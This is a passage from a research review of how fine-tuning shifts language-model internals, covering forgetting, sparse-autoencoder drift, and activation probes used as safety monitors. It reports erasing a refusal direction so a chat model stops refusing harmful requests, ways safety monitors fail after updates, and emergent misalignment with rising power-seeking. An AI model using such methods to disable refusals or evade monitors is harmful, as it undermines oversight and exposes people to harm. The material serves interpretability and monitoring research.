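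As in the grammar experiment, the representation can stay usable when the output fails. But without replay, the means of the old classes soon stop differing along the directions that separate the current classes. These directions belong to the new task, so they change at the switch even if the old vectors do not. The remaining signal from the old classes lies in other directions, where, according to the theory, weight decay multiplies their means by 1 − ηλ at every step. With the researchers' usual settings, η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0001, this signal halves in about 69,000 steps, slightly more than four of their ten CIFAR-100 tasks.

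In this theory, the slow loss comes from weight decay, not accumulated noise. Weight decay also has a protective effect, which Luo and colleagues did not find. It keeps the current class means from growing and adding variance to the old classes' vectors. The theory describes networks after long training on each task and leaves out the early steps, when much of the forgetting probably begins. The experiments did not compare learning rates, so they can't show whether noise also contributes.

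New output weights usually start smaller than the trained ones, and in the study this made the class means grow from task to task. Starting the new weights at the same size as the trained ones stopped the growth but hardly changed forgetting, which is a reason not to attribute every loss to new output layers.

### Speech models that break down and recover

Early in fine-tuning, a model's output can change in a much less orderly way than when it suppresses a few rules. In *Collapse, Repair, and Drift*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three speech-recognition models for 391 steps on recordings of five Chinese dialects, and tested them on both the dialects and Mandarin. They measured the character error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra characters divided by the length of the correct text, so it can exceed 100%.

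At a learning rate of 0.0001, errors on the dialects and Mandarin rose sharply within the first few steps in all three models. At step 3, one model transcribed a Hakka sentence as repetitions of "today" and "only", with an error rate of 200%. Qwen3-ASR and FireRed-LLM soon recovered and learned the dialects, but MiMo-Audio did not. At 0.001, none recovered properly. At 0.00001, FireRed-LLM learned the dialects without any breakdown and kept nearly all its Mandarin.

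The models that recovered regained most of their Mandarin without any Mandarin training data, so the breakdown can't have erased much of it. To locate the problem, Wang and colleagues built hybrids with early layers from the pretrained model and later layers from a fine-tuned one, or the reverse. Near the peak of the breakdown, the error rate depended strongly on where the two parts met. By step 10 the mismatch was generally smaller. The layers had apparently become incompatible for a time, at depths that differed between models.

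After the recovery, Mandarin errors still settled above their original level. To test whether the early breakdown caused this lasting damage, the researchers ran ordinary fine-tuning and used its optimiser state and updates to help a second copy of the model avoid the breakdown. The copy kept its pretrained weights for ten steps, then adopted the first run's optimiser state and applied one eighth of that run's update. Over the next 60 steps, the copy's own updates gradually replaced the borrowed ones and reached full strength. In Qwen3-ASR and FireRed-LLM at a learning rate of 0.0001, this prevented the sharp early rise in errors, but Mandarin errors later climbed towards those of the ordinary run.

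The later damage can therefore occur without a pronounced breakdown. Gradually raising the learning rate over the first 2% of training supports a similar conclusion, because it changed the early peak but left the final error rates about the same.

These results support the idea that fast and slow changes are separate, but they don't match the grammar experiment closely. The breakdown also affected the dialects the models were learning, whereas Luo and colleagues saw a temporary rise in ungrammatical sentences but no comparable failure. The slower damage appeared within a few hundred steps, while the models were still learning from the dialect recordings, so a steady gradient could have caused it. Wang and colleagues measured only transcription errors and didn't probe the models' vectors, so the lasting loss of Mandarin could be a problem of output, representation or both.

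## Reading a fine-tuned model with features found before fine-tuning

A linear probe tests for one property that a researcher chose and labelled in advance, so it can miss changes nobody thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It rewrites activations as sums of a few directions from a learned dictionary, and researchers work out what each dictionary entry, or latent, responds to by looking at the texts that activate it most. They can fit a dictionary to a base model (the model after pretraining but before fine-tuning), then try using it to track thousands of features at once after fine-tuning.

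### How a sparse autoencoder is trained and scored

Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, use a common design called a TopK autoencoder. For an activation vector h, it computes

z = TopK(E(h − b) + c)

ĥ = Dz + b

The encoder matrix E gives one reading per latent, and TopK keeps the k largest readings and sets the rest to 0. Each column of D is the direction of one latent, b and c are learned offsets, and ĥ is the reconstruction. Training minimises the squared error |h − ĥ|². With k = 100, the autoencoder rebuilds each vector from at most 100 of its 65,536 latent directions. Other designs penalise the sum of the latent values (an L1 penalty) or give each latent a threshold below which it outputs 0.

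The usual score is the share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction leaves unexplained. A second score measures the effect on the language model. Researchers replace h with ĥ, let the model continue and compute

loss recovered = (L₀ − L′) / (L₀ − L)

where L is the model's normal loss, L′ is its loss with the reconstruction and L₀ is its loss when zeros replace the activations.

Good scores do not prove that the latents match features the model uses. Shi and colleagues cite work by Korznikov and colleagues (2026) on autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting values. These autoencoders still scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

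### Old dictionaries usually still fit

Kissane and colleagues found in 2024 that autoencoders trained on a base model usually transfer to its chat version. In the chat version of Mistral 7B, the base model's autoencoder raised the loss on web text from 1.70 to 1.80, and one trained on the chat model raised it to 1.78. Replacing the activations with zeros raised the loss to 10.37, so both autoencoders recovered about 99% of the difference. Loss recovered is a lenient measure, because almost any reasonable reconstruction is far better than zeros. The autoencoders differed more clearly in explained variance, which was 61% for the base autoencoder and 69% for the chat one. The base autoencoder also used more latents per token, 126 compared with 101.

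These figures leave out fewer than 1% of tokens, mostly start-of-text markers and line breaks, whose activation vectors are extremely long. When Kissane and colleagues included them, the base autoencoder's explained variance fell to 32%. Training it on another 5 million tokens from the chat model raised this to 65%, whereas a new autoencoder needed 800 million tokens. In the original Gemma 2B, the autoencoder did not transfer at all, probably because fine-tuning had changed that model's weights more than usual.

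Galichin and colleagues measured the effects of new text and new weights separately in six models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. Switching the base model from web text to conversations increased the unexplained variance by about 5%, and switching to the chat model added another 2–3%. The change of text therefore worsened the fit more than fine-tuning did. In Qwen2.5 the fit hardly changed, which they attribute to conversations in the base model's training data.

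### The same directions, active at different times

An old dictionary could fit simply because fine-tuning barely changes the activations. To test this, Galichin and colleagues ran both versions of each model on the same web text and kept only the tokens whose two vectors had a cosine below 0.9. These made up between 13% and 17% of tokens, depending on the layer. For each one they computed

explained ratio = |h_chat − ĥ_chat|² / |h_chat − h_base|²

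where ĥ_chat is the base autoencoder's reconstruction of the chat model's vector. A ratio below 1 means that the reconstruction is closer to the chat vector than the base vector is. The ratios lay between 0.3 and 0.7, so the old directions did capture much of what had changed.

But the active latents often differed. The number active in both versions, divided by the number active in at least one, was between 0.1 and 0.5. With 100 latents active per vector, a pair of vectors shared only about 18 to 67 of them. Galichin and colleagues call this feature drift. In their account, fine-tuning mostly changes when existing features become active and does not add new ones.

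The overlap figures lack a baseline. Moving a base vector just as far in a random direction would also replace some of its 100 largest readings. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell how much of the turnover is specific to fine-tuning.

### Refusal built from old latents

Arditi and colleagues (2024) found that a single direction controls whether a chat model refuses a request. Erasing the direction from the model's activations stops it from refusing harmful requests, and adding the direction makes it refuse harmless ones. Researchers find the direction by subtracting the average activation for harmless instructions from the average for harmful ones, at the last token before the answer.

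Galichin and colleagues tested whether they could build the refusal direction from the base dictionary of Gemma-2-2B. They ran the chat model's activations through the base autoencoder and ranked the latents by how much more active they were on harmful instructions than on harmless ones. They then took the top k latents and approximated the refusal direction as closely as possible with a weighted sum of their directions, allowing no negative weights. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with latents ranked by their activity in the base model.

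| Latents used | Cosine with refusal direction, ranked in chat model | Cosine with refusal direction, ranked in base model |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| 32 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| 64 | 0.51 | 0.34 |

Only five latents appeared in both sets of 64. A cosine of 0.51 means the sum accounts for 0.51², or 26%, of the refusal direction's squared length. The model's vectors have 2,304 dimensions, so the best-fitting combination of 64 random directions would account for about 3% on average.

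The researchers then used the reconstructed direction r, scaled to length 1 for erasing, to change the chat model's behaviour:

erase: h ← h − r(r·h)

add: h ← h + r

They erased r at every layer while the model answered 100 harmful requests, and a separate model judged whether the answers were safe. With 64 latents ranked in the chat model, the share of safe answers fell from 100% to about 10%, as it did with the true refusal direction. With 64 latents ranked in the base model, it fell only to about 70%. When they added r at the middle layer on 100 harmless requests, the chat-ranked version made the model refuse about half of them, while the base-ranked version made it refuse fewer than 5%.

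This is good evidence that directions from the base dictionary can control refusal in the chat model. It does not show that refusal consists only of features that existed before fine-tuning, because about three quarters of the refusal direction lies outside the reconstruction. In the comparison between the two rankings, the chat model also received the instructions in its chat format while the base model received them in a plain one, which could account for some of the difference between the two sets of latents.

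### How a small change can switch a latent

In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B on four separate tasks and ran the activations through public autoencoders fitted before this extra training. Two ways of measuring the change gave very different results. The table gives average cosines between old and new vectors after 2,000 training examples.

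| Task | Layer | Activations | Latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical inference between sentences | 7 | 0.996 | 0.874 |
| Logical inference between sentences | 22 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| School mathematics | 22 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 22 | 0.980 | 0.707 |

The thresholds in these autoencoders help explain the gap. Suppose each of two latents equals one entry of an activation vector, or 0 if that entry is below 2. If fine-tuning changes the vector from (2.1, 1.9) to (1.9, 2.1), the cosine between the old and new vectors is 0.995. But the latent values change from (2.1, 0) to (0, 2.1), which have a cosine of 0. In real activations, a shared offset can also raise the cosine between activation vectors. It affects the latents less because the autoencoder first subtracts a fixed offset.

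A low cosine between latents can therefore result from a small change in the activations, and the information in this example is preserved. Chopra argues that the change in the latents must be genuine because the autoencoder stayed fixed. The activations certainly changed, but the latents can make the change look larger than it was. Random changes of the same size would be a useful comparison here too.

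Chopra's method selects ten latents for every unusual direction of change it flags. It flagged three directions in layer 7 and one in layer 22, so it found 30 altered latents in layer 7 and 10 in layer 22. Chopra also concludes from these counts that safety training mainly disrupts early layers, but the counts reflect only the number of directions flagged.

In *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how widely the change spreads across latents. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 817 mathematics examples, and the 100 most altered latents accounted for 25% of the total change. Setting the most altered latents to zero quickly reduced the model's accuracy in mathematics, while zeroing random latents had little effect. Random latents are a weak control because most latents are inactive on any given text. A better control would be latents that were equally active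 but had changed less.

Their most useful result for the drift account came from putting worked solutions into the prompt, without fine-tuning, and measuring which latents changed most. Of the top 100, 57 were also among the 100 that fine-tuning changed most. Evidently, the model could activate many of these latents in new ways before fine-tuning, given the right context.

### A change that the old dictionary fits badly

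*Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (Prasanth K, 2026) reports a case in which public autoencoders trained on a base model fail to reconstruct the changes that fine-tuning makes to its activations. LoRA fine-tunes a model by freezing a weight matrix and adding the product of two thin matrices, so the update has low rank. The study trained four such updates for Gemma-2-9B and recorded the difference between the fine-tuned and base models' activations at six layers. When the base model's autoencoders reconstructed these differences, the length of the error was 1.13 to 2.46 times the length of the difference. Always outputting zero would give a ratio of 1. New autoencoders trained on the differences had ratios of 0.34 to 0.65.

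The old autoencoders may therefore miss some structure in the update, but the test didn't match their training. They had learned to reconstruct whole activations, which have a different average and scale from the differences between old and new activations. A fairer test would reconstruct the old and new activations separately, subtract one reconstruction from the other and compare the result with the true difference.

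Prasanth K also compared the directions in the two dictionaries. For a typical new latent, the most similar old direction had a cosine of 0.066. The paper says that random directions would give about 0, but that is the average cosine between two random directions. The study took the largest of 16,384 cosines, which is also typically about 0.066 for random directions in 3,584 dimensions. The subspaces spanned by the 256 main directions of each dictionary were on average 74° apart, compared with about 77° for random subspaces of that size.

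New features could produce this result, but so could latents that had barely moved from their random starting directions. The second explanation is plausible because the new autoencoders trained on only about a million token vectors. The fine-tuned models also gave the same outputs as the base model on the test prompts, so it was impossible to check whether the new latents affected behaviour. Prasanth K acknowledges this, and also that the study used a single random seed and did not compare two autoencoders trained on the base model.

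### Features that form and turn during pretraining

Changes are much larger during pretraining, which starts from random weights. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) followed features through the public checkpoints of Pythia and GPT-2 models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. Its method, SAE-Track, trains an autoencoder on the first checkpoint, then starts each later checkpoint's autoencoder from the previous one. For Pythia-410M, the first autoencoder trained on 300 million tokens and each later one on 5 or 15 million. Each latent keeps its index from one autoencoder to the next, so researchers can follow it over time.

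Latents that respond to a single token, such as "century", existed from the start. This is expected, because even a random network gives different tokens different vectors. Latents for broader concepts, such as user authentication in computer code, formed gradually. Some latents changed meaning. One at first responded to the word "firm" in every sense, but by the end responded only when it meant a company.

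To measure this formation, Xu and colleagues took the 25 places in the text that activated a latent most at the final checkpoint. They then went back to each earlier checkpoint and computed

progress = average cosine between the activations at those places − average cosine between activations at random places

For single-token latents, progress was high throughout. For concepts, it usually started low, rose without a sudden jump, and levelled off. Some rise is built into the measure, because the researchers chose the places based on what those places had in common at the end of training.

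The latents' directions also turned a long way during training, and many kept turning after their meaning had settled. To check that this pattern did not depend on the order of tracking, Xu and colleagues also tracked the latents backwards from the final checkpoint and found similar results.

### One dictionary for several checkpoints

A crosscoder avoids having to match separate dictionaries by fitting one to several models or checkpoints at once. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, describe the version for a base model and its chat version. It computes a single set of latent values z from both activations, then rebuilds each activation with separate directions:

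ĥ_base = z₁u₁ + z₂u₂ + … + b_base

ĥ_chat = z₁v₁ + z₂v₂ + … + b_chat

If a latent's direction uᵢ has near-zero length and vᵢ does not, the latent appears to exist only in the chat model.

The same idea works for pretraining. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2026) fitted crosscoders to a series of checkpoints and found that most features begin to form around a particular point in training, and that more complex ones appear later. They connected this with earlier evidence that language models first learn the statistics of text and then learn features. They also traced causal links between how features develop and performance on later tasks.

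*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) compared pairs and triplets of checkpoints, including Pythia models that had seen 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens. Some features changed from detecting specific tokens to detecting abstract groups, such as nouns formed from verbs, even after accuracy had stopped improving. The reconstructions mostly raised the loss by less than 0.2. For checkpoints further apart in training, the increase reached about 0.35 and more latents never became active.

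Early crosscoders used an L1 penalty to keep the number of active latents small. In the notation above, it charges each latent

zᵢ(|uᵢ| + |vᵢ|)

Minder and colleagues showed that this can make a shared feature look new in two ways. They call one of them complete shrinkage. Suppose a feature adds a vector of length 1 to the chat activation and one of length 0.1 to the base activation. The latent's value is 1 and the penalty has a weight of 0.3. For a true length a, the crosscoder chooses the length d that minimises

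(a − d)² + 0.3d

The best choice is a − 0.15, or 0 if that is negative. The chat direction gets a length of 0.85 and the base direction gets a length of 0, so the feature seems to be missing from the base model even though the base model contains it.

The other problem, latent decoupling, arises because the penalty is the same for one shared latent as for two separate ones. One latent with directions of length 1 in both models has a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. Two latents that are always active together, one for each model, also have a total penalty of 2. The crosscoder can therefore represent a shared feature as two separate latents, as if one feature had disappeared and another had appeared.

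To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues take a latent that seems to belong only to the chat model and find the multiple of zᵢvᵢ that best fits the base model's activations. They divide this multiple by the one that best fits the chat model's activations. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both. They detect decoupling by repeating the calculation on the crosscoder's reconstructions, and shrinkage by repeating it on the reconstruction errors.

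In a crosscoder trained on Gemma 2 2B with the L1 penalty, 3,176 latents appeared to belong only to the chat model, but both problems affected many of them. Minder and colleagues then trained a crosscoder with BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed number of the largest latent values across a batch of texts. BatchTopK doesn't directly penalize short directions, and it discourages using two latents for one shared feature because the second takes a place that another latent could use. The chat-only latents in this crosscoder showed almost no sign of either problem.

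Some of the new latents found by the crosscoder represented false information, personal questions and different reasons for refusing. This seems to conflict with Galichin and colleagues' claim that fine-tuning mainly reuses old features, but the two methods define a new feature differently. If a chat model often activates several old directions together, an autoencoder trained on the base model can describe the combination with its existing latents, while a crosscoder can assign it a single new latent.

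### Retraining moves latents even in a frozen model

SAE-Track retrains its autoencoder at every checkpoint, so a latent's direction can change because the model changed or because the autoencoder did. *Null-step control for SAE feature drift*, a set of data and code released anonymously with a paper under review, proposes separating the two effects by retraining the base autoencoder with exactly the same procedure on activations from the frozen base model. Since the model is frozen, any change in a latent's direction in this control comes from retraining alone.

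Suppose a latent's old and new directions have a cosine of 0.90 after retraining the autoencoder on a fine-tuned model. If the control also gives about 0.90, that cosine is no evidence that fine-tuning moved the feature. If the control gives 0.99, fine-tuning is a more likely cause. The control makes sense regardless of the anonymous paper's results, which are provisional. The researchers repeated the autoencoder training with different random seeds but did not repeat the fine-tuning, so their measurements may not hold for other fine-tuning runs.

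Xu and colleagues did not run this control. Tracking backwards does not replace it, because the autoencoder still retrains at every step, so their finding that directions keep turning after a feature's meaning has settled is uncertain. Their finding that concepts form gradually is better supported, because they also measured it directly on the model's activations at fixed places in the text. Kissane, Galichin, Chopra and their colleagues avoided the problem in their main tests by keeping the old autoencoder fixed.

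Two dictionaries can differ considerably even when the model hasn't changed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, with different random starting weights. They matched latents between the two autoencoders to maximize total similarity, and counted a match as shared if the encoder directions and the decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. By this measure, 42% of 32,768 latents were shared in Pythia-160M, and 30% of 131,000 in Llama 3 8B.

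When nine autoencoders for Pythia were compared, about 35% of the latents in each still had no match in any of the others. Many of these had clear meanings, so an unmatched latent is not necessarily noise. Agreement between autoencoders fell with dictionary size and rose with training time. Autoencoders with an L1 penalty were more consistent than TopK ones, but in crosscoders the L1 penalty caused the false differences.

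Differences between random seeds probably don't explain Prasanth K's result on their own, since at most 0.02% of the new latents had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with any old one. But they could easily explain a study in which a third or half of the latents seemed to change. Reconstruction scores can't rule this out, as *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also warns, because autoencoders that work equally well can contain different latents.

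*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found that latents that reappear across seeds carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The unstable latents matter little individually and mostly respond to rare surface patterns in the text. But they are not random, since in a synthetic model with known features, different autoencoders learned the same low-dimensional subspace and divided it into different latents.

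Suppose a feature varies within a plane, as a position on a map does. One autoencoder might learn directions for north and east, and another might learn north-east and south-east. The closest latents would have a cosine similarity of 0.71, although the two dictionaries contain the same information. Comparing whole subspaces before and after fine-tuning would avoid mistaking this difference for drift.

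## Probes on a model that keeps training

Engineers can use a linear probe to monitor a language model, for example by detecting harmful requests from its activations. They usually fit the probe once, but the model may keep changing. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) describes two ways a probe can then fail. In one experiment, the content the probe was meant to detect disappeared from the activations, and in another it only moved.

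The work began with natural-language autoencoders, which explain activations in words. One language model turns an activation vector into a sentence, and another turns the sentence back into a vector. A close match between the two vectors is treated as evidence that the sentence is accurate, but Dingeto found that sentences with false details often produce a close match too.

Dingeto trained small transformers on 120,000 artificial stories in order to know exactly what an activation could contain. Each story fills a template with a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending, drawn from lists of 8 to 20 words. The probes read one vector from the fourth of eight layers, after the name, place and object have appeared but before the activity and ending, so no probe should predict those last two better than chance.

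### Content that the training objective removes

One possible remedy for false explanations is to train the model itself so that its activations move toward their own reconstructions. Dingeto tried this at several strengths, and each time the training removed story content that probes had been able to detect, while perplexity stayed the same. Newly trained probes also lost accuracy, so rotation of the content alone can't explain the loss.

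The objective rewards this loss. Write an activation as h = r + e, where r is the part that the reconstruction captures and e is the part that it misses. The squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction is then

|h − r|² = |e|²

and the model can reduce it by shrinking e. Suppose one axis stores the place as ±2 and another stores the object as ±1, and the reconstruction recovers only the place. The penalty is 1, but it falls to 0 if the model stops storing the object. Self-supervised encoders have the same incentive to discard whatever their predictor cannot predict.

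The ordinary language-modelling loss would counteract this if the model needed the object at that point in the text. The model probably doesn't need it there, because a transformer can attend to the earlier token where the object appeared. Dingeto also reports that replacing the vector at this position barely changes the model's behaviour. Unchanged perplexity is therefore poor evidence that a particular vector has kept its content.

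Dingeto concludes that the information is gone, but the experiment used only linear probes. The paper also gives no accuracies for this experiment, so the size of the loss is unclear.

### Content that moves away from the probe

In the other experiment, Dingeto fitted probes to a model and then continued its ordinary training. Within 1,500 steps, the probes had fallen to near chance in all three runs. To test whether the content was still there, Dingeto converted the new activations back into the old ones, as Filus and colleagues had done for image networks. The conversion was an affine map, which is a matrix A plus an offset a:

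h_old ≈ A·h_new + a

The fit used about 7,000 pairs of activations and no labels. The old probes regained their normal accuracy on the converted activations in all nine cases, but apparently only three of these involved further training. The other six were pairs of models trained from different random starts, where the probes had also failed when moved from one model to the other.

Dingeto then restricted the map to find out what kind of change it had to undo. Rotation alone recovered about half of the lost accuracy. Recovering nearly all of it took a non-orthogonal change, which alters lengths or angles, with a rank of about 16 to 64. These figures come from three pairs of models, and only one pair was the same model before and after further training.

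A two-dimensional example shows why rotation may not be enough. Let f measure how French a text is, and let d measure how much it is about dogs. The two have equal variances and are uncorrelated. The activation is (f, d), and the probe reads the first entry. Further training rotates the activations by 90° and then stretches them by a factor of three along the diagonal (1, 1).

| Step | Activation | Old probe's reading | Share of the variance in f recovered |
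|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (f, d) | f | 100% |
| After the turn | (−d, f) | −d | 0% |
| After the stretch | (f − 2d, 2f − d) | f − 2d | 20% |
| Repair by rotation only | (2f − d, 2d − f) | 2f − d | 80% |
| Repair by a full linear map | (f, d) | f | 100% |

If the new activation is (x, y), the full map recovers the French feature as (2y − x)/3. The stretch affects a single direction, so it is a rank-one change. If training had instead flattened the activations onto the diagonal, only the sum f + d would remain, and no map could separate the two features.

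### Where probes last longer

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested the same repair on two larger models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. The probes detected four kinds of content at six depths. Duan froze them, then either fine-tuned the model with LoRA or quantised it (stored its weights with fewer bits). Duan measured the probes' AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, which is 0.5 at chance.

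After quantisation, AUC fell by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of tests. After LoRA fine-tuning, it fell that far in 43% of tests, and in 54% when the fine-tuning started from a quantised model. The type of content also made a large difference. The table combines all the updates, and its last column shows the change in the share of positive examples that a probe detects when its threshold allows 1% false alarms.

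| What the probe detects | Median change in AUC | Tests with a fall of at least 0.05 | Median change in share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | −0.089 | 57% | −0.07 |
| Harmful requests | −0.024 | 36% | −0.10 |
| High-stakes situations | −0.014 | 21% | −0.12 |
| Requests a model should refuse | −0.005 | 8% | −0.03 |

A small fall in AUC can therefore hide a serious loss for a monitor that must raise few false alarms.

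Most of the content was still readable. In 42 tests, freshly trained probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. In a separate set of tests, realignment without labels repaired all 111 failing probes. Duan's criterion for a repair was lenient, requiring only that it recover half of the lost AUC or raise AUC above 0.70, but typical results were much better. For personal information, realignment brought AUC to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. Random rotations and maps fitted to mismatched pairs made the probes worse.

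Dingeto cites this as the same drift at a larger scale. The repair is similar, but the damage was much milder, with a median fall in AUC of about 0.04 after LoRA instead of a collapse to near chance.

Some probes still work without adjustment after a model is trained further. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes to detect unsafe requests on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, then tested the same probes on two successors of each model, a chat version and a version fine-tuned on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. The direction from safe to unsafe requests turned by 17° to 35° in the successors, but the probes' AUC changed by at most 0.027 on the main test set.

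A probe responds only to movement along its own direction. If the classes separate along a new direction at an angle θ to the old one, the old probe still measures a fraction cos θ of their separation, which is 0.87 at 30°. AUC depends only on how the examples rank, so a 13% loss of separation can have little effect on it when the classes are well separated. In the reasoning models, the probes kept between 88% and 98% of the separation.

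The content the probes were trained on may explain part of this stability. Tsatsos trained them on XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe requests that use similar alarming words. Duan used the same set for the probe that held up best, so neither result is good evidence of how well probes for personal information would hold up.

How well a probe transfers also depends on which tokens it reads. In *Represented but misread*, the authorship probes transferred well at the tokens of the text but only partially where the model forms its answer. In one model, they hardly transferred at all at the answer position on newspaper texts. Duan's probes read the last token of a chat prompt, while Tsatsos averaged over the last eight tokens of plain text, which could explain some of the difference between their results.

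Drift also depends on the kind of training. In a preliminary check, Tsatsos found that reinforcement learning alone barely changed models' activations, with cosines of at least 0.9998 between old and new. Drift can also be slow late in pretraining. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would succeed on benchmark questions. One type, fitted at step 200,000, still had an AUC of about 0.75 at the final checkpoint, while another type fell from 0.67 to 0.56. These probes predict success, so their results are weak evidence of how long a probe for specific content would last.

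### Movement along fixed trait directions

Researchers can also use old directions to measure how far a model has moved. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) did this for emergent misalignment in *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*. Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning on narrow harmful data, such as bad medical advice, makes a model behave harmfully on unrelated topics.

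They chose seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. For each trait, they gave the original model instructions that encouraged it and instructions that opposed it. The difference between the average activations, scaled to length 1, became the trait's direction dₜ. During fine-tuning they averaged the model's activations over 115 neutral prompts and computed

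Δsₜ = (h̄_now − h̄_start)·dₜ

for each trait. Across 48 LoRA runs on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, one axis accounted for 78.6% of the variance in these seven numbers. Movement along it mainly meant lower values for harmlessness and helpfulness and a higher value for power-seeking.

The trait directions overlap, so a single movement registers on several of them and could make one axis look dominant. After the researchers corrected for this overlap, the main axis still accounted for 67% to 98% of the variance in each model. The pooled figure of 78.6% was 24 points above the 95th percentile for simulated drift in random directions. Leaving out any one of the four training datasets barely changed the axis's direction (cosines of at least 0.989), and the axis stayed similar for LoRA updates of rank 4 to 128.

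Harmless training can also move a model along this axis, so movement alone does not show misalignment. In Llama and Gemma, mathematics training moved the model in nearly the same direction, only less far. A closer comparison used models fine-tuned on reckless or safe answers to the same prompts about extreme sports. The safe answers moved Llama 72% as far as the reckless ones did, but produced no misaligned responses, while 22% of responses were misaligned after training on the reckless answers. Using all seven numbers together was more informative. A classifier that did so missed 4 of 217 dangerous checkpoints and raised 5 false alarms on 251 safe ones.

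Under full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights, movement along the axis levelled off by step 10, compared with about step 60 under LoRA. The researchers measured it every ten steps, so it was nearly complete by the first measurement. The classifier fitted to LoRA runs still ranked the full fine-tuning checkpoints well, with an AUC of 0.93, but it missed 22% of the dangerous ones at its old threshold. It never flagged models that were already misaligned at the start, probably because it measures only movement from the starting point.

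The value for harmlessness can fall because the model represents harmlessness more weakly, because the average activation has shifted, or because the trait's direction has turned away from the old one. Nghiem and colleagues therefore treat the seven directions as a shared coordinate system, not as separate measurements of each trait.

### Maintaining a probe

Anyone who uses a probe to monitor a changing model should recheck the probe after every round of fine-tuning. A fixed interval such as a thousand steps could be too long, since full fine-tuning can move the activations within ten steps. Realigning the probe means mapping between the old and new activations, which requires either the old weights or stored activations for a fixed set of inputs. Fitting this map doesn't require labels, but checking the repaired probe does. The check should include the alarm threshold as well as AUC, because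 lowering every score by the same amount leaves AUC unchanged but can push dangerous inputs below the threshold.

The paired inputs must also cover the relevant content. If they are all in English, the map is undetermined along any direction that only French text uses. A successful repair also restores the old probe's mistakes. Tsatsos's probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless requests in a test set designed to sound harmful, and converting new activations into old ones would not correct that.

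Realignment cannot restore content that the new activations no longer contain, and ordinary training can cause this loss. Dingeto trained Pythia-160M together with linear classifiers that predicted chosen content from its activations, including which of 64 words appeared eight tokens earlier. Adding the classifiers' errors to the model's loss kept this content readable, and a newly trained probe identified the word 99% of the time. Dingeto then continued training the model without the classifiers. The accuracy of newly trained probes fell to 32% after 250 steps and 17% after 2,000, close to the 12% to 15% for a model that never had the extra training. Training on new text from the original source gave almost the same result, so a change of text did not cause the drop.

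Restoring the classifiers' loss on every tenth step kept accuracy at 89%. In earlier runs, training with a continuous classifier loss raised the language-modelling loss by about 0.01, which was indistinguishable from zero. But probes for words outside the chosen set did no better than probes on an ordinary model, so engineers have to decide in advance which words they will want to probe for.
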